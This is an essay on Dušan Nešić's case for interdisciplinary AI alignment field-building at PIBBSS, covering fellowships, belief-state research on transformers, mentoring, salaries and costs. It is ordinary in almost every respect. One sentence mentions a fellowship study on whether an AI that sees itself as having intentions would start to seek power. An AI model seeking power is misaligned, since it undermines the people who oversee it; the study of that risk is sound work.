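# Dušan D. Nešić's case for interdisciplinary field-building in AI alignment

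## Nešić, PIBBSS and the sources for his views

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. The field is young and few universities train people for it, so small non-profits do much of the recruiting and teaching, which their staff call field-building. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week research programme in London, supports field-building with the common argument that whether AI goes well depends largely on how many talented people work seriously on the problem.

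Dušan D. Nešić has worked in field-building since 2022 as head of operations at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, law and other disciplines into alignment. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name and Nešić often uses it too.

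### Nešić's career

On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Nešić describes himself as a professor of finance and economics, public speaking trainer, corporate coach and entrepreneur. He built up charity clubs in China with no budget and helped them open in new cities and universities. He writes that the inefficiency of charity work always bothered him, and that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, was what he had been looking for.

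PIBBSS gives more of his background in a funding application on Manifund, where donors choose among public proposals. According to the team biography there, Nešić had spent ten years running companies and non-profits, among them EA Serbia and Rotary service clubs. He was also working on a finance PhD on designing financial institutions for a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that reshapes the economy and society. He co-founded ENAIS, a European network for AI safety, and sits on its board. He is also a trustee of CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool, England, that houses people doing this kind of work.

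His early forum posts are mostly about charities. Nešić published an introduction to international charities outside effective altruism in June 2022, launched EA Serbia that October, and in August 2023 wrote about what the movement could learn from Rotary's local clubs. He still states on his profile that effective altruism should do more outreach to existing charities. This resembles PIBBSS's approach of recruiting established academics into alignment, but the resemblance deserves little weight because others had founded PIBBSS on that idea before he took over its operations.

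He has also done field-building of his own, on a much smaller scale. In 2023 he opened AI Safety Hub Serbia, an office for visiting and local researchers. In a comment on Manifund he said it cost about 550 euros a month, including utilities, for a room with inherited furniture where six people could work comfortably. The early visitors, including a PIBBSS fellow, came largely because visa rules required them to spend time outside the EU and they wanted to stay close to it. Others planned to come for the cheaper medical care. Nešić lives in Serbia and has written about the pull of the San Francisco Bay Area, which he visits two or three times a year. He thinks people underrate the benefits of living with family and away from a hub. In his view this protects against burnout, because in a hub a person's friends and income can all depend on the same movement.

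Part of his work is explaining AI safety to outsiders. On the forum LessWrong, where he writes as DusanDNesic, he mentions speaking to audiences from students to politicians. He tells them that "we GROW AI", which he finds more intuitive than calling it a black box. The phrase likens ChatGPT to genetic engineering and pharmaceuticals, and contrasts it with PowerPoint, whose makers know how it works.

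### PIBBSS from 2021 to 2026

Nora Ammann, whose background is in political theory, complex systems and the philosophy of science, founded PIBBSS with a colleague known as TJ in 2021, according to the funding application and Ammann's own account. PIBBSS dated its inception to 2022 in a later call for applicants, presumably because its first fellowship ran that year. In *PIBBSS*, a one-sentence entry in the Alignment Forum's index of topics, Ammann (2022) wrote that its purpose was to help knowledge move into alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. An early call for fellows included a wider range of fields than "natural" suggests, naming legal theory, political economy, social anthropology and media studies alongside ecology and neuroscience.

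Nešić took charge of operations in autumn 2022, after the first cohort, and ran the second with Ammann in the summer of 2023. Later that year PIBBSS began choosing researchers, whom it calls affiliates, for longer stays. Affiliates receive a salary for six months, with possible extension to twelve or more, to pursue a largely self-directed research agenda with regular calls, quarterly retreats and quarterly progress reports. While choosing the first group, PIBBSS expected to take four to six people and had the staff to support more, but not the money. That group started in January 2024. PIBBSS also searches other fields for promising research agendas and for people who could lead them, which it calls horizon scanning.

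Nora Ammann was director until spring 2024, according to the application. She announced that she was leaving to become a technical specialist at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, in a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. She wrote that she had not considered leaving until the programme's director encouraged her to apply. She stayed on as president of a new board, and Nešić and Lucas Teixeira replaced her as a joint executive team. Nešić kept responsibility for all operations, while Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months earlier and had been managing the affiliates' research, took over research. Teixeira has a background in philosophy, anthropology and computer science, and had worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, where they helped to run an earlier programme for new alignment researchers.

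The new name was in use by 29 December 2025, when Nešić advertised three openings at "Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS)". They were a fellowship in London from June to September 2026, two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output), and a full-time operations job, more than half of it event planning. The affiliate programme seems to have slowed by March 2026, when PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page had a notice that the organisation was not actively enrolling anyone new.

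PIBBSS expanded its fellowship in 2026 by scheduling a second cohort after the summer one in London. The new cohort is planned for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with places for about 20 researchers. It is the fellowship's first cohort in the northern winter and its first in the southern hemisphere. PIBBSS counted more than 73 alumni when it announced the cohort. In June 2026, Nešić's forum profile still listed him as director of operations.

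### How a fellowship runs

*Retrospective*, the report on the 2023 fellowship that Ammann and Nešić signed as Nora and Dusan, gives the fullest account of a single cohort. They accepted 18 fellows, typically doctoral students or postdocs, and found 11 mentors for them among alignment researchers. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor. The organisers allowed this only when they liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work alone.

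The programme opened in mid-June with a retreat of four or five days, where the fellows met each other, some of the mentors and other safety researchers. TJ designed reading groups that introduced them to the main issues in AI risk, and visiting speakers presented lines of research in the field. The fellows worked from home for the first half of the summer, then all moved to Prague for the second half, about six weeks, where PIBBSS provided lodging and desks in a shared office.

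Each fellow spent the three months on one research project, usually with a mentor. Ninell Oldenburg, for example, wanted artificial agents that can learn to cooperate with the human institutions around them, and built a simulated world with several agents. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of rules, and infers those rules by watching who follows them and who breaks them. Oldenburg tested whether agents that start with different beliefs about the rules end up with one stable set in common. The simulation included property norms and payment for work that benefits the group. Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan, who later joined the PIBBSS board, published a paper from the project at AAMAS 2024, a conference on multi-agent systems.

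Fellows wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end. Each covered their goal and plan, their progress so far, how they expected the work to reduce risk, and a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and asked why. The reports, the Prague residency and the public symposium were all new in 2023. The symposium drew about 170 people and closed the programme in mid-September, directly after a final retreat. Ammann and Nešić thought all three changes had helped, and credited the reports in particular with more and better finished research. Organising the programme took two people the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs, with some outside help on applications and reading groups.

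According to its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS kept most of this the following year but moved the programme to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, and had fellows there for the full three months. It also hired a separate programme director, Clem von Stengel, who used the location to arrange extra sessions with researchers in the city. PIBBSS dropped the closing retreat because the budget was tight. The team regretted this more than it had expected, because it had underestimated how much a clean ending mattered to the fellows. The plan for Cape Town again includes both an opening and a closing retreat.

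### How far each source speaks for Nešić

Comments under his own name are the best evidence of what Nešić personally believes. They are short, and most have nothing to do with recruiting researchers. On LessWrong he has discussed parenting, apologising too much, and whether analysing love diminishes it. When he discusses what the field needs, he tends to show how sure he is and where he got the idea. In one comment he reports a PIBBSS mentor's view that alignment needs more philosophers, and adds that he currently believes it too. In another he hopes that organisations will work on gradual disempowerment, the worry that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of what they do, but says he is unsure what such work would look like.

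In at least one comment from the same account, however, Nešić began by saying that he was answering on behalf of PIBBSS. The comment describes what PIBBSS would do with donations and calls its work "mostly focused in non-prosaic directions", meaning away from research on current machine-learning systems and methods. That is the organisation's position. He was evidently content to state it, but this is weaker evidence of his own view than if he had argued for it himself.

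Ammann and Nešić wrote the 2023 retrospective together and use "we" throughout, so its views can be attributed to Nešić, but not to him alone. Outsiders cannot tell who drafted which part. The reasons it gives for the programme probably came from Ammann, who had been leading PIBBSS since 2021. The bylines on the Alignment Forum also suggest this. Ammann and a co-author wrote the reflections on the 2022 cohort, and Ammann alone wrote an essay on alignment as "navigating the space of intelligent behaviour". Nešić's name first appears on the call for the 2023 fellowship. In the retrospective, the two were also judging a programme they had run themselves, and writing partly for readers who wanted to form an opinion of its impact.

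Nešić posted the 2024 retrospective from his own account on 20 December 2024, after Ammann had stepped down as director. It has no named author, and "we" refers to the whole team. Nešić is likely to be the source for the parts about matters he was in charge of, such as the move to London and the retreat they could not afford, even if someone else wrote them. The verdicts on the fellows' research could just as easily come from Teixeira or von Stengel. PIBBSS kept a fuller version for funders.

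The Manifund application is the most useful source on strategy but the hardest to attribute to any one person. The team wrote it to raise money, it describes Nešić in the third person, and its long passages on which kinds of research to back concern Teixeira's half of the leadership. Most of the text seems to date from the summer of 2024, but one line on spending priorities is from January 2025. The application is therefore evidence of what PIBBSS thought at the time, but of what Nešić thinks only where he makes the same point elsewhere. He does endorse it as a description of the organisation, since his comment on PIBBSS's behalf refers readers to it for details. The donors' remarks below the application, the longest by Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger training programme for alignment researchers, are outsiders' opinions of PIBBSS.

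## Why alignment might need researchers from other disciplines

PIBBSS staff usually make several claims together when they argue for recruiting researchers from outside machine learning. A reader could accept some of these claims without accepting the rest. They come from different people, and Nešić has argued for only some of them under his own name.

### The premises and who holds them

PIBBSS argues in its funding application that engineers who build physical systems can rely on mature theory, but AI developers have no science from which they could deduce that a system is safe. It compares this with the early history of bridges, when builders worked by trial and error and many bridges collapsed. Civil engineers can now estimate the probability that a bridge will fail under a given load. To explain why several disciplines have to contribute, PIBBSS gives the example of vaccines, whose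 safety depended on immunology, microbiology and epidemiology.

Nešić makes a similar point to general audiences with the phrase "we GROW AI". Writing as DusanDNesic, he concedes that it gives up a little accuracy to be easy to grasp. The phrase conveys that developers lack understanding, but not who should supply that understanding. His comparison with pharmaceuticals also fits the application's argument poorly, since drug companies establish safety largely through trials and seldom by deduction from theory. The likely reply is that trials are too dangerous for very powerful AI. The application's goal is systems that work as intended "on the first critical try".

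Ammann develops this into a general problem in Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, a podcast interview from her time as director. Scientists normally test their ideas on the thing they want to understand. But the AI systems that worry Ammann most may not exist yet, and she would not want to learn about them by letting them fail, so researchers have to study something else. Many study today's machine-learning systems and assume that future ones will resemble them. Others reason about an ideally rational agent and assume that very capable AI will behave much like one. PIBBSS studies intelligent behaviour in brains, cells, ecosystems and economies, assuming that similar principles govern it whatever the system is made of. Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow who had studied predatory army ants, tried this by testing whether groups of language models develop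 abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

Teixeira holds a version of this view. They read PIBBSS's founding mission as a bet on learning from physical systems that exist today, including current AI. They think current AI is arguably a closer approximation to future AI than the natural examples are, though still only a stand-in. Ammann and Teixeira make this part of the case more than Nešić does. It also weakens as AI advances, because researchers who can examine a highly capable system directly have less need of a substitute.

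In the 2023 retrospective, Ammann and Nešić wrote that many fields outside computer science have useful, perhaps critical, insights and methods for reducing AI risk. They knew of no other programme designed to bring people from those fields into technical safety research. Their claim about the value of other fields is more modest than Ammann's about common principles of intelligence. A mathematical tool can work on a neural network even if neural networks and brains have little in common, but a finding about brains applies to neural networks only if the two are alike in the relevant way. In its reflections on the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS warned about such differences and said it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it".

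Ammann and Nešić also thought that a wider range of methods would make the field's understanding of risk more robust and spread its bets. Spreading bets is useful because one approach may succeed where another fails. On robustness, Ammann said in the interview that researchers should distrust any single analogy, but can have more confidence in a conclusion that several analogies support. That holds only if the analogies would go wrong for different reasons. Brains, ant colonies and ecosystems are all products of evolution, so analogies to them could all support a conclusion that is true of evolved systems but false of AI.

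Nešić's remark about philosophers is a separate argument that does not depend on studying natural examples of intelligence. He was agreeing with a mentor who wanted philosophers to work on foundational issues and thought they were needed more than additional prosaic researchers. Nešić added that "we need to figure out some philosophy FAST" even if advanced AI comes soon. He does not say which questions he means. PIBBSS has hosted philosophical work, such as George Deane and Giles Howdle's research during the 2023 fellowship on whether an AI that regards itself as having intentions would become better at planning and start to seek power. But a short timeline is also the usual reason for preferring research with quick results, and Nešić does not explain how the philosophy would be finished and used in time.

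### Adam Shai and computational mechanics

PIBBSS's most prominent example is Adam Shai, who spent over a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. He trained rats on simple tasks to study how expectations affect processing in their visual cortex. In an interview with Filan (2024), *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Shai recalled being shocked when he tried ChatGPT about a week after its release. He had thought that intelligent behaviour must depend on features of brains such as recurrence, in which signals loop back through a circuit, but ChatGPT's network had a much plainer structure.

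The idea Shai brought to AI, computational mechanics, came from physics. It grew out of chaos theory and information theory, and studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Shai had read about it about eight years earlier but had never found a way to use it in neuroscience. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later joined PIBBSS's board, encouraged him to apply it to neural networks and separately wrote to Paul Riechers, a physicist with a doctorate in the subject. Shai and Riechers were doubtful at first because transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, are not recurrent.

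The central concept is the belief state. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s while cycling through three states. In state A it always prints 0, in state B it always prints 1, and in state C it prints either with equal chance before returning to A. An observer who knows these rules but not the machine's current state starts by giving each state a probability of one third. If the machine prints 1, it cannot have been in A, and it is twice as likely to have been in B as in C. The machine has since moved to the next state, so the observer now gives C two thirds and A one third. If it prints another 1, it must have been in C, so the observer knows it is now back in A.

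If it prints 0 instead, A and B become equally likely. The observer then expects a 0 or a 1 with equal chance, just as at the start, but has ruled out C and so knows more about what comes later. A belief state therefore contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. In general, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here η is the row of current probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the machine, starting in a given state, prints x and moves to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. With three states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For some machines, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

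Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that this shape would appear inside a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol. They trained a small one on strings from a three-state machine called Mess3 and recorded its residual stream, the numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each symbol. Using linear regression, they found a plane within the stream's 64 dimensions on which the recorded points formed the predicted fractal. Regression can produce patterns that are not there, so they also ran it with the belief states shuffled among the inputs, and the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data kept out of the regression.

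The researchers tested a second machine that prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its belief states imply the same prediction for the next bit, so a network trained only on next-bit prediction might have merged them. The transformer kept them apart, although the pattern was visible only when the researchers combined all its layers. Distances between points in the network matched distances between belief states much more closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) than distances between next-bit predictions (R² of 0.31).

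The experiments were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shai and colleagues also showed only that the belief states were present, and did not test whether the network used them. Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to take the work further.

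One puzzle was how a transformer could track beliefs, since Bayesian updating goes one symbol at a time, while attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier symbols, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, calculated what an observer would believe after adding up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with older symbols counting for less. This gives a different fractal from full Bayesian updating. They found this fractal in the network straight after the attention step, and the full Bayesian one after the next step.

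Scale was another difficulty, because each independent part of the world multiplies the number of possible states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes combined into a single stream of tokens. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of states but only 10 to track the five processes separately, and the trained networks used about 10. Early in training, they tended to track the processes separately even on data where this made their predictions worse.

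The strongest evidence from full-sized language models came later in 2026. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden machines, most of them designed for the study. At the best layer for each pairing of model and machine, they recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the belief state inside a model with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use their belief states to make predictions, which the 2024 experiments could not show. Balcells and colleagues caution that the effect might come from the part of a belief state that encodes the next token. They also chose machines that the models could predict well, and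 strings of letters are far simpler than language.

Tests with ordinary text have given weaker results. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for similar shapes and found 13 candidates. Five passed at least one version of the main test, which measured whether position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, and he called the evidence preliminary. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) had a language model write ordinary text while nudging it in one of eight directions, with the choice of direction changing in a fixed pattern. A small transformer trained on the text tracked the nudges with an R² of 0.49 against an ideal observer. But a control model trained on text whose nudges changed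 in no particular order scored 0.41, so most of the match came from recognising the current nudge and little came from learning the pattern.

Shai's case is good evidence that a theory from outside machine learning can make testable predictions about language models. It is much weaker evidence that brains and AI share principles of intelligence, because computational mechanics is a general theory of prediction and Shai's beliefs about brains had misled him about ChatGPT. He does trace his way of designing experiments to neuroscience. He used to look for the simplest version of a mental ability that a rat could learn, and he now looks for equally simple versions to train a transformer on. The benefit for safety is still mostly prospective. Shai hopes the theory will lead to benchmarks for interpretability tools and better tests of what models can do.

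PIBBSS deserves part of the credit. It supported Shai as an affiliate, Teixeira co-authored the 2024 paper, and Shai told Filan that PIBBSS had helped the pair start Simplex. But the collaboration began before Shai became an affiliate, and Ammann has acknowledged that the ideas were already relatively mature. Riechers also learned much of the machine learning he needed as a MATS scholar, and the Astera Institute was funding Simplex's expansion (Simplex, 2025).

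### Gabriel Weil and Matthew Clarke

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, moved into alignment through the 2023 fellowship. Weil's project concerned tort law, under which people can sue for compensation for harm. Weil proposed strict liability for advanced AI, which would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care. Some disasters would be too large to insure against, so Weil would add punitive damages to make developers take those risks into account beforehand. PIBBSS reported in its application that people in AI safety had reviewed the work favourably and that Vox had covered it. By then Weil was on the PIBBSS board, so the application's praise is not independent.

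The proposal uses law to change AI companies' incentives, rather than as an example of intelligent behaviour from which to learn about AI. A lawyer was well placed to write it, and it would be just as useful if intelligence had no common principles.

Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 fellowship from biomedical research and worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many "features" in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. Only a few features are active at a time. Clarke found that they do not occur independently, and that their combinations follow a heavy-tailed pattern, with a few far more common than the rest. Researchers often examine features one by one, so they could misinterpret any that carry their meaning as a group. Levinson's later search for belief states also looked at groups of features.

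In its 2024 retrospective, PIBBSS credited Clarke's scientific background with bringing "valuable methodological rigor" to the field. Rigor is a plausible benefit of hiring experienced scientists, but it is different from an idea taken from another discipline. The retrospective does not trace the finding to anything in biomedicine, and someone trained in machine learning could have run the same check.

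### Difficulties with the argument

In the survey at the end of the 2023 PIBBSS programme, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be no use in interpretability. The same fellow still thought that biological and artificial networks might share certain regularities, and that one neuroscience approach, which studies the geometry of activity across many neurons, belonged alongside existing methods. A careful supporter of PIBBSS would expect roughly this, but it means that researchers have to test each method to see whether it carries over, and some of that work will produce nothing.

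PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress, but too little of it became work they could share during the programme. It blamed this partly on a lack of structure and partly on academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for full papers when a forum post would have reached other researchers sooner. Applying a field such as evolutionary biology to current AI methods also required new concepts and a knowledge of machine learning that many fellows lacked, and PIBBSS had not taught them enough machine learning. Ammann and Nešić were considerably happier with the research in 2023, and more of the 2024 projects dealt with present-day systems. The improvement suggests that better support helps, though PIBBSS was also recruiting more experienced fellows by then.

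PIBBSS has also attracted fewer researchers who study social systems than biological ones, though its name includes both. Its 2022 cohort included about four people from neuroscience and cognitive science and three from biology, but only two economists and one computational social scientist. PIBBSS said it had underperformed at attracting legal and political theorists, institutional economists and sociologists, and called this a missed opportunity. Most of the 2023 projects were again about natural or biological systems. Ammann and Nešić still believed that social systems had valuable lessons to offer, and said the imbalance arose because they had more success engaging people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

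This imbalance may only reflect where PIBBSS had contacts, and its projects on social questions, such as Weil's and Oldenburg's, are among those it promotes most. But the imbalance weakens two parts of its case. Using several approaches protects against shared error only if they really differ. The application also justifies a new interdisciplinary science partly by the economic, social and political upheaval that AI could cause, which is not an obvious subject for neuroscientists.

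The cases of Shai, Weil and Clarke show that researchers from other fields can do relevant work in alignment. They don't establish how often this happens, because PIBBSS picked them out afterwards as highlights. Its application lists five such pieces of research, when it had supported about 50 fellows. PIBBSS expected much of its value to come from a few big successes. If so, many modest or failed projects would not count against the programme, but it would also be hard to judge from a handful of cases, since one success as large as Shai's could be luck. A better test would be to follow every project from the start, including those that led nowhere, and compare the results with those of similarly funded researchers trained in machine learning.

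## Recruiting researchers, and the shortage of mentors and money

The researchers PIBBSS wants usually have a career already and are not looking for work in alignment. Its funding application describes recruits as essentially "from mid-PhD to Professor", and PIBBSS presents this seniority as an advantage over other programmes. The call for the Cape Town cohort targeted doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, but anyone with comparable experience could apply, whatever their credentials or country. Eligible fields ranged from mathematics and physics to linguistics and media studies, and applicants did not need a project in mind. The 2024 cohort included a journalist, Shaun Raviv, who spent the summer studying AI safety to write about it for a wider audience.

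In an early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nešić called for "a stronger, more deliberate push", backed by funding, to open professional groups and attract mid- and late-career people from many industries. He also wanted more effort in countries where effective altruism had no presence, and less priority for university groups. He was writing about the whole movement, whose causes include global poverty and animal welfare, so the comment is weak evidence of what he thinks alignment needs. Elsewhere he applied the idea to alignment, inviting readers trained in evolutionary biology, sociology, economics, law or neurology to contact PIBBSS.

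Some obstacles to reaching such people are practical. Nešić wrote that to attend one of the movement's main conferences, he had to go without his passport for one to two months during the visa process, which cost up to half an average Serbian salary before flights and housing. Events can matter a great deal for senior recruits. Fernando Rosas, a specialist in complex systems with more than 125 peer-reviewed papers, said in a testimonial for PIBBSS that he had no idea how to start working on AI safety until he went to one of its retreats in March 2024, and he was an affiliate by that summer.

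### Selection

Nešić described the selection process in the comments on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), after Kidd had urged PIBBSS to publish it. According to Nešić, people who knew PIBBSS well, such as board members, alumni and mentors, read the CVs and letters of motivation. They later judged work trials, for which applicants wrote a research proposal and a "research consolidation", presumably a synthesis of existing work. Interviews and matching with mentors followed, and then the final decision, which Teixeira said in the same discussion was up to the mentors. A strong applicant could therefore miss out because no suitable mentor had room.

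Nešić wrote that PIBBSS had raised its standards as it became better known, so the number of people passing the first stage had stayed the same for two years. He thought the system worked at that size but would have to become more robust if the fellowship grew, and he was not sure PIBBSS wanted it to grow. However, PIBBSS has since added the Cape Town cohort.

For that cohort, applicants sent a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and optional work samples. Three rounds of interviews then covered their research interests, a project proposal and their match with a mentor. PIBBSS now helps applicants develop the proposal during the interviews. This suits people from other fields who do not yet know which alignment problems their expertise fits, but it may make proposals harder to compare, because each is partly the interviewer's work.

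PIBBSS recruited affiliates differently. Nešić said that it looked for a proven record of excellent research and relied on personal recommendations and very limited public rounds, because it had so few places. It also hoped to find candidates through horizon scanning. Teixeira described the affiliateship as the lower-variance programme, and said that PIBBSS relied more on its own research taste and that of its horizon-scanning team when choosing affiliates, since it would be supporting them. PIBBSS meant to take more chances with the fellowship. Recommendations are an easy way to fill a handful of places, but they favour people whom PIBBSS's contacts already know, even though PIBBSS wants to bring in outsiders.

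Clem von Stengel, who ran the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should seek public feedback on its selection, and didn't think it was doing this very well. Von Stengel wanted people outside AI safety to have a say too. Ammann gave one of the few concrete targets for a cohort when she said she thought roughly 10 to 15% of it should be empirical machine-learning researchers or projects, or two or three people in a group of 18. Above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential.

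### The mentor shortage

A newcomer from ecology or law needs guidance from someone who knows what alignment researchers have already tried, and few such people have time to spare. In 2023, when PIBBSS had 11 mentors for 18 fellows, it let a few proven fellows work alone. Ammann and Nešić judged afterwards that this had "essentially worked well", and thought it could partly relieve the mentor shortage across the field. This approach also costs little, but it helps only the people who need a mentor least.

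PIBBSS's second answer is to pair theorists with machine-learning engineers. It says senior people from theoretical fields often lack experience running experiments on neural networks, so it gives them an experienced engineer and teaches them to write scalable, reproducible code. PIBBSS says this significantly improved the experimental side of Shai's work, where Teixeira supplied the engineering experience. An engineer can take over the practical part of a mentor's job, but a theorist may still need someone to point out that a question is already settled or has little to do with safety. The engineers were in short supply too. PIBBSS's 2024 retrospective listed more technical support for experiments among the improvements that fellows and mentors wanted.

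The organisation also hopes that people it trains will go on to mentor others. Its application cited Shai, who was about to take on scholars at MATS, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at Toronto and a 2024 fellow, who planned to direct his own students towards alignment projects. In December 2024 the retrospective described Liokumovich only as "potentially supervising" such students. Professors are attractive recruits on this reasoning, since one who changes direction may bring a whole research group along. But the gain takes years, and much of it goes to other programmes. Shai's mentoring at MATS, for example, helps the field but does not give PIBBSS another mentor for its next cohort. PIBBSS did benefit directly from von Stengel, who was an affiliate and a mentor before running the fellowship.

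Choosing more experienced fellows also eases the shortage of mentors. Ammann and Nešić reported that fellows in 2023 had about three years more research experience on average than those in 2022. For 18 fellows, that is about 54 extra years in total, too many for one or two senior recruits to explain. One mentor that year wrote that the project had gone about as well as possible "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance", and another mostly listened each week to what the fellow had found. These comments show that a fellow can need little supervision, but PIBBSS chose which ones to publish, so they don't show how many fellows needed so little.

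In the 2024 survey, six of eight mentors rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher. Eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and a majority found the mentoring more useful than their typical work. With only eight answers, one different answer would change the first result from 75% to 63% or 88%. Even if the eight were a random sample of possible mentors, a standard 95% confidence interval for that result would run from about 35% to 97%.

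Even with more answers, the ratings might be biased, because the organisers were asking about their own programme and the mentors were rating projects they had helped to choose and guide. In such a small group, the mentors might also have expected the organisers to recognise their answers. It is hard to tell whether 7 is a high score without asking mentors elsewhere the same question. Willingness to mentor again is somewhat better evidence, because mentoring takes time, but answering "somewhat likely" is not a commitment. The number of mentors who came back would be more convincing.

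### Salaries and location

Nešić made his best-known argument about money in a LessWrong thread that began as a Facebook discussion. Akash's *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* (2023) reproduced a list of ways to turn money into impact by Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds. Larsen suggested raising the pay of independent alignment researchers to about $150,000 a year, depending on location. One reader was surprised that they earned less than this, since skilled people could easily make more even in a fairly cheap area such as Dallas–Fort Worth. Another had asked for $150,000 in 2020 to cover a mortgage and daycare, and had felt guilty because most applicants seemed to want a third to a fifth as much.

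Nešić replied that researchers need not all live in the Bay Area or London. He wrote that for $150,000 a year, a funder could hire "three top professors from Eastern European Universities" full time, and that they would be happy about it. He was already considering opening research hubs outside the most expensive cities.

A commenter replied that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get the money immediately, and that the problem was that such people were not applying. The thread also raised the shortage of mentors and managers. Funding professors to do their own research costs much less overall than funding people who need oversight. The reader from the salary discussion liked the idea of cheaper hubs but said an offer has to compete with other offers, whatever the local cost of living. Some professors might accept less because of family, autonomy or belief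 in the cause, but this reader did not want a funding strategy to rely on that.

Nešić agreed in part. He said that AI safety jobs are usually fairly easy to do remotely and, in his experience, have a better culture than most universities. He also questioned whether the competing offers exist, arguing that people in Eastern Europe usually cannot find such well-paid work because others nearby will do the job for less. He thought generous salaries there would be good value as long as these experts remained underused. He knew people in the region who would make good researchers but were unaware of the problems or of what the field paid, and said he was trying to change that.

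Nešić's answer is fair on salaries, provided that other employers do not also start hiring remotely. He largely concedes the point about applications, since people who have never heard of a field do not apply to it. Money would then be better spent on finding and persuading them, as PIBBSS does. Akash similarly observed that some of the valuable grants in an earlier programme went to people who would never have thought to apply. Nešić did not answer the point about oversight. A professor can work independently in their own subject and still need a guide to alignment, as PIBBSS's first cohort had shown.

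### The Belgrade office

In 2023 Nešić put part of this idea into practice by opening a Serbian office, which later became Belgrade AI Safety. It offered cheap desks in a country where Western visitors can stay without a visa for three months in every six. Russian and Chinese citizens could stay indefinitely if they crossed the border once a month, which took about three hours and cost 25 euros. Nešić also wanted space ready for researchers who might have to leave their countries suddenly, as some Russians and Ukrainians had in 2022.

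Nešić hoped to have about five people in the office at any time. After ten months, one researcher worked there most days, and guests had come from PIBBSS and the research groups Timaeus and Arb. One visitor stayed for about two months and later became a PIBBSS fellow. But two planned events did not happen, and in the funding application Nešić and his colleagues described the office as underused. Volunteers ran it in their spare time. The grants covered rent but no salaries, and when they ran out in 2024, Nešić paid the difference himself for a while. Austin Chen of Manifund contributed another $1,100, but worried that small sums would keep the office open without making it busy enough to be valuable.

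The office improved Nešić's standing more than he had expected. Serbian academics took him more seriously once he had a physical space to offer them, and he felt he had more influence with politicians. This is the project's closest connection to his argument about professors. Most of the recorded visitors were already working on AI safety and needed somewhere convenient to stay, and the project did not offer local academics a salary. The office's low use is therefore some evidence of the demand for desks in Belgrade, but very little evidence of whether $50,000 a year would bring Eastern European professors into alignment.

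### What a fellow costs

PIBBSS's cost figures can look contradictory. Nešić put the cost of one more fellow at about $20,000 for three months, based on the previous year. In its application, the organisation put it at $30,000, but warned that this might be too high, and estimated $50,000 for an affiliate for six months. Yet it asked for at least $1.2 million in the same application to run a programme with ten fellows.

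| Budget | Period | Technical staff | Fellows | Budget per fellow | All fellows at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 12 months | 4 | 10 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million | 18 months | 7 | 20 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| $5.1 million | 24 months | 8 | 40 over two years | $127,500 | $1.2 million |

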